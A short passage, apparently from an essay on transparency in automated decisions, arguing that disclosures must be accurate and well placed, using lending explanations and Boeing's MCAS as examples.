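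Disclosure serves these purposes only if it is accurate, since an applicant who is given an invented reason cannot challenge the real one. Schor and colleagues add that disclosure can conflict with privacy, and that too much information can make a system harder to understand. For example, a lender that sent every applicant 80 pages of model documentation would explain very little.

Separating duties from predictions also gives designers more choice about where to put information. A full record of what an automated agent did and why can help investigators after an accident without appearing on the operators' screen. Boeing could have told pilots about MCAS in the flight manual and in training without adding anything to the cockpit display.
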